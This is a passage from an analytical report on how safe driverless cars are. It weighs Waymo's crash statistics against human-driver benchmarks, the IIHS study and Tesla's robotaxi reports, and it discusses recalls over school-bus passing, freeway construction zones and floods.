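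With monthly figures and W = 0.6, last month counts for 60% and the month three months earlier for only about 4%. This weighting is sensible for tracking trends but loses most of the statistical benefit of a long record. If the car drives the same distance every month, the weighted average is about as precise as a simple average of 2.3 months of data.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them by version would leave too little data in each group, and that researchers often group different versions of a safety technology, such as automatic braking. Combining the miles is reasonable for finding out whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it doesn't show whether the next release is safe. Waymo says it tests that separately before release.

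Zhao and colleagues calculated how much credit old miles deserve. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver given the strong initial confidence described earlier. The number of extra miles the new version needs depends on how sure engineers are that it is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
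|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Miles driven by the old version can't reduce the doubt about whether the update made things worse. Even a 1% doubt requires 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessment can no longer rely on a strong belief in the design.

The strict view therefore goes too far. Miles driven before an update can still count for a lot, but only if engineers have strong evidence from another source that the update did not make the car less safe.

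### What simulation and scenario tests can add

Simulation can supply some of that evidence. A company can test every new release in the same scenarios before using it to carry passengers, including scenarios too dangerous to stage on a road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, human drivers caused these crashes, so reconstructing them is a poor way to find mistakes that only software would make.

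Scenario results can be turned into an overall crash rate:

crash rate = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

where f is how often a scenario comes up per mile and c is the chance that the car crashes in it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 10,000 miles, and the car hits one in every 10,000 of them. This scenario then adds one collision per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing that the chance is no higher than that takes 30,000 simulated runs without a collision. On the road, the car would have to drive 300 million miles to meet the same situation 30,000 times.

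The saving is enormous, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is and how complete the list of scenarios is. A scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the calculated rate, even if it injures many people in reality. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also note that injuries are very difficult to simulate accurately. Tests with a real car avoid some of these problems but cover far fewer situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) assesses one skill at a time, such as responding to a traffic light or to a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane.

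Companies can also limit the harm while they collect the remaining evidence on the road. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys its cars in stages. At each stage, it uses the safe driving so far to calculate a cautious estimate of the chance that the next stretch will also be failure-free. The company exposes few people to the cars while that estimate is low.

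## What the crash records of driverless cars show

Nearly all the good evidence about how often driverless cars crash concerns Waymo, because other American robotaxi companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

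Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it files under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to tell NHTSA about crashes of automated vehicles. It then uses its benchmark for local human drivers to calculate how many crashes they would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
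|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

(Waymo publishes the rates and the size of each reduction, and the counts follow from them.)

### How firm is the 95%?

With only three serious crashes, chance could have changed the figure considerably. A fleet that averaged 0.62 serious crashes over this distance would have three or more only 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 8.77 would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Those averages are the ends of the 95% confidence interval. They are 1% and 15% of the 58 crashes expected at the human rate, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, where the counts are much larger, the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to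 85%.

Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes than expected by December 2025, a reduction of 92%, which implies three crashes when about 38 were expected. The total was still three six months later, after about 100 million more miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes. If Waymo's true rate was 8% of the human rate, it had about a one in five chance of having no serious crashes in those six months.

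The total may also be low because Waymo depends on police reports. It counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury, and it marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that it uses police reports because the figures for human drivers come from them too. In June 2026 an SUV travelling at high speed hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's report of the crash appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The total apparently doesn't include this crash, since it was already three in December.

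A few missing crashes would not change the result much. If Waymo's cars had been in 12 serious crashes instead of the recorded three, they would still have had 79% fewer than human drivers, with a confidence interval of 64% to 89%.

### Which crashes became rarer

An overall reduction in crashes could hide a type of crash that driverless cars have more often than human drivers do. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles, up to January 2025. They divided crashes into 11 types and found no statistically significant increase over the human benchmarks in any of them. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Rates of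 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower.

The pattern was much the same by June 2026, after nearly five times the distance:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
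| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Follows from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Nearly half of the injury crashes avoided were at intersections. Rear-end crashes fell much less, and they make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected with human drivers.

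Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, someone crashed into a moving Waymo. Front airbags do not normally deploy when a car is hit from behind, so these rear impacts probably also explain why airbags inside Waymo's own cars deployed 95% less often than the human benchmark, a bigger reduction than the 82% for airbags in any vehicle.

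Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent one of its cars, which was not yet qualified for freeways, onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

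The comparison with human drivers leaves out this crash, even though a Waymo mistake led to it, because nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo excludes such crashes because police records also omit vehicles that weren't hit. The rule is fair to both sides, but it leaves uncounted a kind of harm that a very cautious car might cause more often than a person would. Only two of the 78 crashes Understanding AI reviewed involved no contact with the Waymo, so the effect on the totals is probably small.

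A car that brakes for no good reason could also cause rear-end crashes that get blamed on the driver behind. Understanding AI found a couple of possible cases, including a car that stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have been there. If this happened often, Waymo's cars would have more rear-end crashes than human drivers do, but they have about half as many.

### An outside count

In July 2026 the insurers' research institute IIHS released its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study removed the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, whereas Waymo raises the human figures to allow for unreported crashes.

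The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm striking a car. They also dropped two with no usable description, which left 736.

The three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They accepted an answer if two of the three agreed, and discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They counted every "maybe" as a "yes" to avoid making the cars look safer than they were.

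These judgements are subjective, but a rough check supports them. Police involvement appears in the federal records for 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

Of the 159 reportable crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. The researchers compared these with police-reported crashes on ordinary streets in the same urban areas:

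| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

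The confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The human total gives a lot of weight to Los Angeles, where Waymo had driven little at the time. Weighting each city by Waymo's miles there makes little difference, giving a reduction of 67%.

The Austin result is almost no evidence of how safe the cars are there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two. The interval runs from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 38 times as far in Austin and had 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark there.

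The San Francisco result deserves more attention, because 25 crashes are enough to take the 35% seriously. Part of the explanation is the human figure. According to Waymo, police records in California miss many crashes that only damage property. In the IIHS data, about half of the human crashes recorded around San Francisco injured someone, compared with fewer than a third in Phoenix. This difference is more likely due to minor crashes missing from the Californian records than to crashes being so much more severe around San Francisco. The human figure also covers Oakland and other nearby areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself.

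Counting only injury crashes removes most of the problem of minor crashes missing from the records. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes for Waymo in San Francisco, though this figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

### Why 68%, 82% and 95% do not conflict

Waymo's cars avoid a larger share of severe crashes than of minor ones. IIHS's 68% covers every crash that a person would report, even one that only dents a bumper. The 82% covers crashes that hurt somebody, and the 95% covers only those with a serious injury or death.

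The same trend appears within the IIHS study:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 0.86 | 2.35 | 63% fewer |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |

The overall 68% falls between these two figures because it covers both groups of crashes, along with a few of unknown severity. The figures are likely to differ by outcome. A driverless car that obeys signals and speed limits can avoid most collisions at intersections, which are often violent, but it can do little about a distracted driver who rolls into it at a red light, and that kind of crash seldom injures anyone badly.

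Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS reports 0.28. The two figures cover different periods and define injury crashes differently. Waymo counts any alleged injury, whereas the IIHS researchers usually left out a crash if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Waymo's rate for human drivers is also higher, at 3.77 against 1.49, partly because it includes unreported crashes. Since both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times the IIHS ones, the reductions relative to human drivers are almost the same, at 82% and 81%.

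### Objections to the comparison

**Waymo is assessing the safety of its own cars.** Its researchers designed the method and wrote the peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues. However, the raw crash reports are public, and Waymo lets anyone download the list of crashes behind each result. IIHS later found a large reduction using its own method, though its researchers Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist of good practice for such studies.

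The IIHS study still depends on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions. If its cars were no safer than human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to produce a 68% reduction, which is more than small errors or generous rounding could explain.

The correction for unreported crashes favours Waymo, but only modestly. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars still have 74% fewer. In the airbag comparison, which has no such correction, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer crashes.

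Waymo chose a benchmark that makes human drivers look worse than the IIHS benchmark does. The difference is large in San Francisco, where the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.27 in the IIHS one. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's figure only to 4.56. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area.

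Waymo's choice better matches where its cars drive, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The comparison least favorable to Waymo uses the broad count of its injury crashes and the low IIHS rate for human drivers in all the cities. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower (0.67 against 1.49), even though its count includes minor injury complaints that the human rate leaves out.

Speed limits are harder to adjust for, and Teoh and colleagues could not do it because nobody knows how many miles people drive at each limit in these cities. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. A fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Some of the reduction may therefore come from Waymo's cars using slower streets. Waymo's benchmark covers the same areas where its cars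 drive, which should help, but it doesn't match the exact streets.

The figures count every crash regardless of fault, including the many in which somebody hit a stationary Waymo. The human benchmark also includes blameless drivers, so ignoring fault doesn't give Waymo an advantage. If anything, it hides how seldom the cars seem to cause crashes. Teoh and colleagues thought that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 driverless crashes and possibly in another five. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), citing a local news investigation, reports that Arizona police blamed the Waymo in 13% of 71 crashes they documented.

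Insurance claims also take responsibility into account, because a liability claim succeeds only if the insurer or a court holds the driver's side responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles, published by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues in 2024. Waymo reports that the study found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. A second study by the two companies, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reduction in property damage claims was 86% when compared with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021.

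These results make it unlikely that Waymo's cars often cause crashes in which other people merely seem to be at fault. But Waymo helped write both studies, and outside researchers can't check insurance data as easily as federal crash reports.

About half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's driverless crashes were empty, which lowers the injury figures because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. If crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes, 15 of the 33 occupied cars were in injury crashes, compared with six of the 31 empty ones. If the empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have been 66% instead of 75%.

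Empty cars therefore account for some of the reduction in injuries, but for much less than half of it. Crashes that damage only property became rarer as well, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. (For the people who would have been in the car, of course, the advantage is a real benefit and not a statistical trick.)

### Deaths

At least three fatal crashes had involved driverless Waymo cars by August 2026.

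The first fatal collision in federal records involving a car without a driver happened in San Francisco in January 2025, Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported. An empty Waymo was waiting in a line of cars at a traffic light when, according to police, a speeding vehicle hit the line. The crash killed a passenger in another car, and a dog. Shaban reported that nobody was blaming the Waymo. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but a human operator was behind the wheel, looking at her phone.

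In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe was pulling into a parking lot when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. Understanding AI based this account on Waymo's report to regulators and mentions no police finding about blame.

The third crash happened in Dallas on 7 August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that, according to police, a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The Waymo was empty and had been travelling at about 24 mph. Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026) reports that it slowed before it touched him and that police said nobody was at fault.

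The San Francisco and Tempe deaths are probably two of the three serious crashes in Waymo's data. The third may be a November 2023 crash in San Francisco (The Machine Record, *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*). The fleeing car hit a Waymo and another vehicle that had entered the intersection on green, then struck two pedestrians on the pavement. If these are the three crashes in the data, another vehicle ran into the Waymo in each one.

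Only the San Francisco and Tempe deaths belong in a calculation with the 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash happened after June 2026 and outside the five areas, so including it would require adding the miles driven since June and in other cities.

The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, which would give three, counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

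Two fatal crashes instead of six would be a 67% reduction. But drivers who averaged six would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes to 21% more. The record is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out that Waymo's cars are involved in fatal crashes as often as human drivers are.

With two fatal crashes, the one-sided limit of 6.30/n falls below the human rate at about 286 million miles, and in June 2026 Waymo was about a month's driving short of that. A third fatal crash in the same cities would raise the threshold to about 350 million miles. A conclusion that Waymo's rate is lower would therefore be weak, because one crash could overturn it. It is weaker still because the human rate includes faster roads than Waymo mostly uses and leaves out Atlanta.

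In both fatal crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo. Excluding the deaths for that reason would be fair only if the human total also excluded every driver who was hit through no fault of their own, and the IIHS data don't identify those drivers.

The 82% reduction in injury crashes is indirect evidence of fewer deaths, as long as the remaining crashes are no more than about five times as deadly as those of human drivers. Two of Waymo's 183 injury crashes (1.1%) killed someone. The share for human drivers is about 0.6%, calculated by dividing the IIHS rate of fatal crashes by Waymo's figure for the human rate of injury crashes. Waymo's injury crashes have therefore been about twice as deadly so far, but with only two fatal crashes, that ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

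## What the crash records leave out

Waymo's low injury rates cover only crashes involving one company's cars, on ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas with little snow. To judge self-driving cars as a whole, we also need to know about other companies, other conditions, and dangerous acts that happened to hurt nobody.

### Crashes without mileage

The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes, but not how far their vehicles drove or whether a person was driving at the time. NHTSA designed it mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. Researchers use the crash reports anyway because, as IIHS points out, no other national data on these crashes exist. According to the institute, only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

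A crash count means little without the number of miles driven. For 2021 to 2024, the IIHS researchers found 89 crashes involving Waymo vehicles that a person would have reported to the police, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company) and 10 involving everyone else. If Cruise's cars drove 10 million miles, they crashed five times per million miles, slightly more often than human drivers in the same study, but if they drove 25 million, they crashed half as often as human drivers. The totals also combine supervised and unsupervised driving, and a person was supervising in 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes.

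Crash counts from before and after a 2025 amendment to the reporting rules aren't comparable. Until it took effect, companies had to report a car that scraped its underside entering a parking lot. IIHS president David Harkey said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

The reports also depend on companies to describe crashes fully. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first crash reports left out the dragging, and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for the omission.

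The same order covers driverless trucks, such as Aurora's in Texas, and their crash records have the same gap. Waymo's record is a poor substitute for truck data, because a loaded 36-tonne truck at 65 mph has more than 80 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 30 mph. The right comparison for driverless trucks would be professional truck drivers on the same freeways.

The order doesn't apply to crashes in China, so Baidu's Apollo Go taxis there don't appear in the American data. Judging their crash rate would require a benchmark from the same Chinese streets, and the choice of benchmark could change the result as much as it does in San Francisco.

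### Tesla's two systems

Tesla sells car owners Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is driver assistance because a person must watch the road. It also runs robotaxis on a modified version of the same software, and began removing the human safety monitors from them on 22 January 2026.

Motorhead (2026), a newsletter sharply critical of Tesla, counted 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 to September 2026 in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. The car had no monitor in 24 of those crashes, and the newsletter estimates that cars without monitors drove nearly 2 million miles. That gives about 12 crashes per million miles, three times the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the IIHS study.

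But the 24 include every crash that Tesla had to report, however minor. In the IIHS study, a person would have reported only 22% of such crashes to the police. Applying that share here leaves about five crashes, or 2.6 per million miles, which is lower than the rate for human drivers. If the share were 50%, the rate would be six per million, which is higher than the human rate. The true share is probably above 22%, because the 2025 amendment removed many trivial incidents from the data. The newsletter's headline is therefore stronger than these crashes can support, but they don't show that the cars are safe either.

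The number of injuries is too small to show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. At least one of the driverless crashes put somebody in hospital. Human drivers would have had about three injury crashes over 2 million miles, but a fleet with the same injury crash rate would have one or none about a fifth of the time.

In five of the 43 crashes, a remote operator was steering the car, according to Tesla's descriptions. In four of those, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla still marked its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it left the remote operator out of the field for who was driving. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Someone who counted only the coded fields would blame the software for a crash that a person caused, and would miss that the software had needed human help.

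The figures for Tesla's supervised system are much larger and even harder to interpret. Motorhead counted 950 crashes with an airbag deployment in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. More driving would produce more crashes even if the system hadn't changed. More of the driving was also in cities. Tesla's own safety reports show that the share of miles off highways rose from 36% to 42% over about the same period.

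Tesla says drivers using Full Self-Driving have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Even if this is right, the figure measures the driver and the software together. Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that federal investigators had confirmed the driver overrode the system in one fatal crash.

### The school buses

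A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone has broken the law but hasn't crashed, so the company doesn't have to report it under the Standing General Order. NHTSA found out from the press that Waymo had this problem. The agency's opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and nothing from the manufacturer.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

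In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July, but those miles could not have revealed a fault introduced by the August release.

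Waymo sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by then. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations. By late January the Austin total was 23, and Education Week (2026) quotes a district spokesperson saying the violations had continued after the recall. Both districts asked Waymo not to operate while children travel to and from school.

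At least one of the later violations had a different cause. In the Austin incident of 12 January that the NTSB described, the car drove on after a remote helper gave the wrong answer to a query from the car about the bus. A software fix that made the car keep waiting for buses would not help if a wrong answer from a person could still make it drive on.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency kept the total confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

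The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence that it failed than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while up to nine school months passed between the fix and the query. Even if monthly incidents had fallen by three quarters, most would still have come after the fix. But a successful fix should have brought incidents close to zero, and 23 violations in one district by January suggest that this one did not.

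Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, as five did on 12 January. Nobody can say whether Waymo's cars do it more or less often, because that would require knowing how many stopped buses they encounter.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a line of traffic and run across the road in front of the Waymo, hidden by an SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries. A remote helper called the emergency services.

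KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's claim that the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo also says that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with that driver.

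This comparison shows that the car reacted well, but it doesn't test whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the other children, crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

Those two miles per hour may have mattered. Over a given braking distance, a car braking equally hard loses the same amount of speed squared, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo lost at least 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. If it had been going at 15 mph and braked at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. Waymo's model driver would still have hit her at 15 mph, but at about 11 mph instead of 14. (This ignores the fact that she would also have had slightly longer to get out of the way.)

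Waymo's figures rightly count the collision as an injury crash. The robotaxi either prevented a serious injury or failed to slow down near a school, depending on which human driver you compare it with.

### Blocking the emergency services

A stationary robotaxi can do harm that crash databases don't record. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, a deputy constable had to climb into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews. Tandon and colleagues had already collected similar cases. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked streets at once, and the company had to suspend its service.

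If a car delays an ambulance by two minutes and someone dies as a result, no crash has taken place. Such deaths are therefore missing from both Waymo's figures and the benchmark for human drivers, who also delay ambulances. Measuring this harm would require dispatch records that show how long each vehicle, self-driving or human-driven, delayed a crew.

Self-driving cars have also had trouble with police officers directing traffic. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall after a collision at a junction. The car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver who lost sight of the officer would normally remember being told to wait.

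### Freeways, floods and new cities

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where its cars have repeatedly driven into construction zones. Six entered them in Phoenix over two days in April 2026, passing signs that the ramps were closed. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation that the software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. All 13 entries happened on three days, as we would expect when every car shares the same software and meets the same roadworks.

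Waymo stopped its freeway service, updated the software and started again on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another construction closure, on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department's decision also mentioned an incident on another freeway involving highway patrol vehicles. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic there. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every market.

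Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed-lane incidents. But construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and at 65 mph a car has nearly five times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph.

The recalls over 12 months make up a list of problems that injury rates barely register:

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
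| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Software, finished before filing; NHTSA is reviewing it |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, until a final fix |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software, finished in June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Still in development |
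| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software, finished on 6 November |

(The size of the November recalls comes from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.)

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at a lower speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This was sensible, but it means the crash record will contain little evidence about how the cars handle floods, while the benchmark still includes human drivers' crashes in bad weather.

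Snow is a larger gap. It hides lane markings and lengthens braking distances, and the five areas in Waymo's comparison get very little of it.

New cities are a smaller problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas. That is three times as many as Waymo's comparison covers. Each new city starts with too few miles to judge, as Austin did. Injury crashes can be judged fairly soon, because at the human rate in the IIHS study, about 2 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. It will be years before any single city has enough miles to judge deaths.

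### How much the failures should count

The argument for discounting these failures is that the injury figures already include most of the harm they have done. If a car hits a child while passing a school bus, the crash is counted in Waymo's total, which by June 2026 was more than 800 injury crashes below the human benchmark. To cancel out that difference, the failures would have to have done as much harm that the data missed, by delaying ambulances or causing collisions between other vehicles. Nothing suggests harm near that scale. If a city banned the cars because of the school bus failures, more people would probably be injured, including children.

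The argument for taking the failures seriously is that a lack of injuries proves little when there have been few chances for one. Schools in Austin and Atlanta documented 29 illegal passes by January, and no one reported an injury. By the same reasoning as for a fleet with no deaths, 29 passes without an injury rule out only a risk above about 10% per pass. If the true risk were 1%, there would still be a 75% chance of no injuries in 29 passes. A 1% risk would be alarming for a manoeuvre that the whole fleet might repeat. One car driving into a road crew at speed could also kill several people.

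Waymo's repeated failures also weaken the case for counting miles driven on old software as evidence that new software is safe. The August 2025 release made its cars worse around school buses, and the later fixes were less complete than the company had believed. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, told KQED in January that Waymo could issue patches and that the fleet "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". He also said Waymo was not entirely at fault in every school bus case. By November, its cars had again driven into freeway construction zones after a recall meant to prevent it, and federal regulators were asking why they had kept passing school buses.

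The crash records give someone choosing between a Waymo and an average human driver for a trip across Phoenix good reason to choose the Waymo. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars on freeways, or in Minneapolis in January, can't rely on the same figures, because hardly any of the miles they cover were driven in those conditions. California's regulator made roughly this distinction in November, when it took Waymo's cars off the freeways but left them on city streets.

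## Who would attack, and what miles without attacks prove

Unlike snow or roadworks, an attack happens only if somebody decides to carry it out. Whether attacks are likely or serious enough to matter compared with a robot's other hazards (premise 4) therefore depends partly on what people want and what easier ways they have to get it.

### Easier ways to cause a crash

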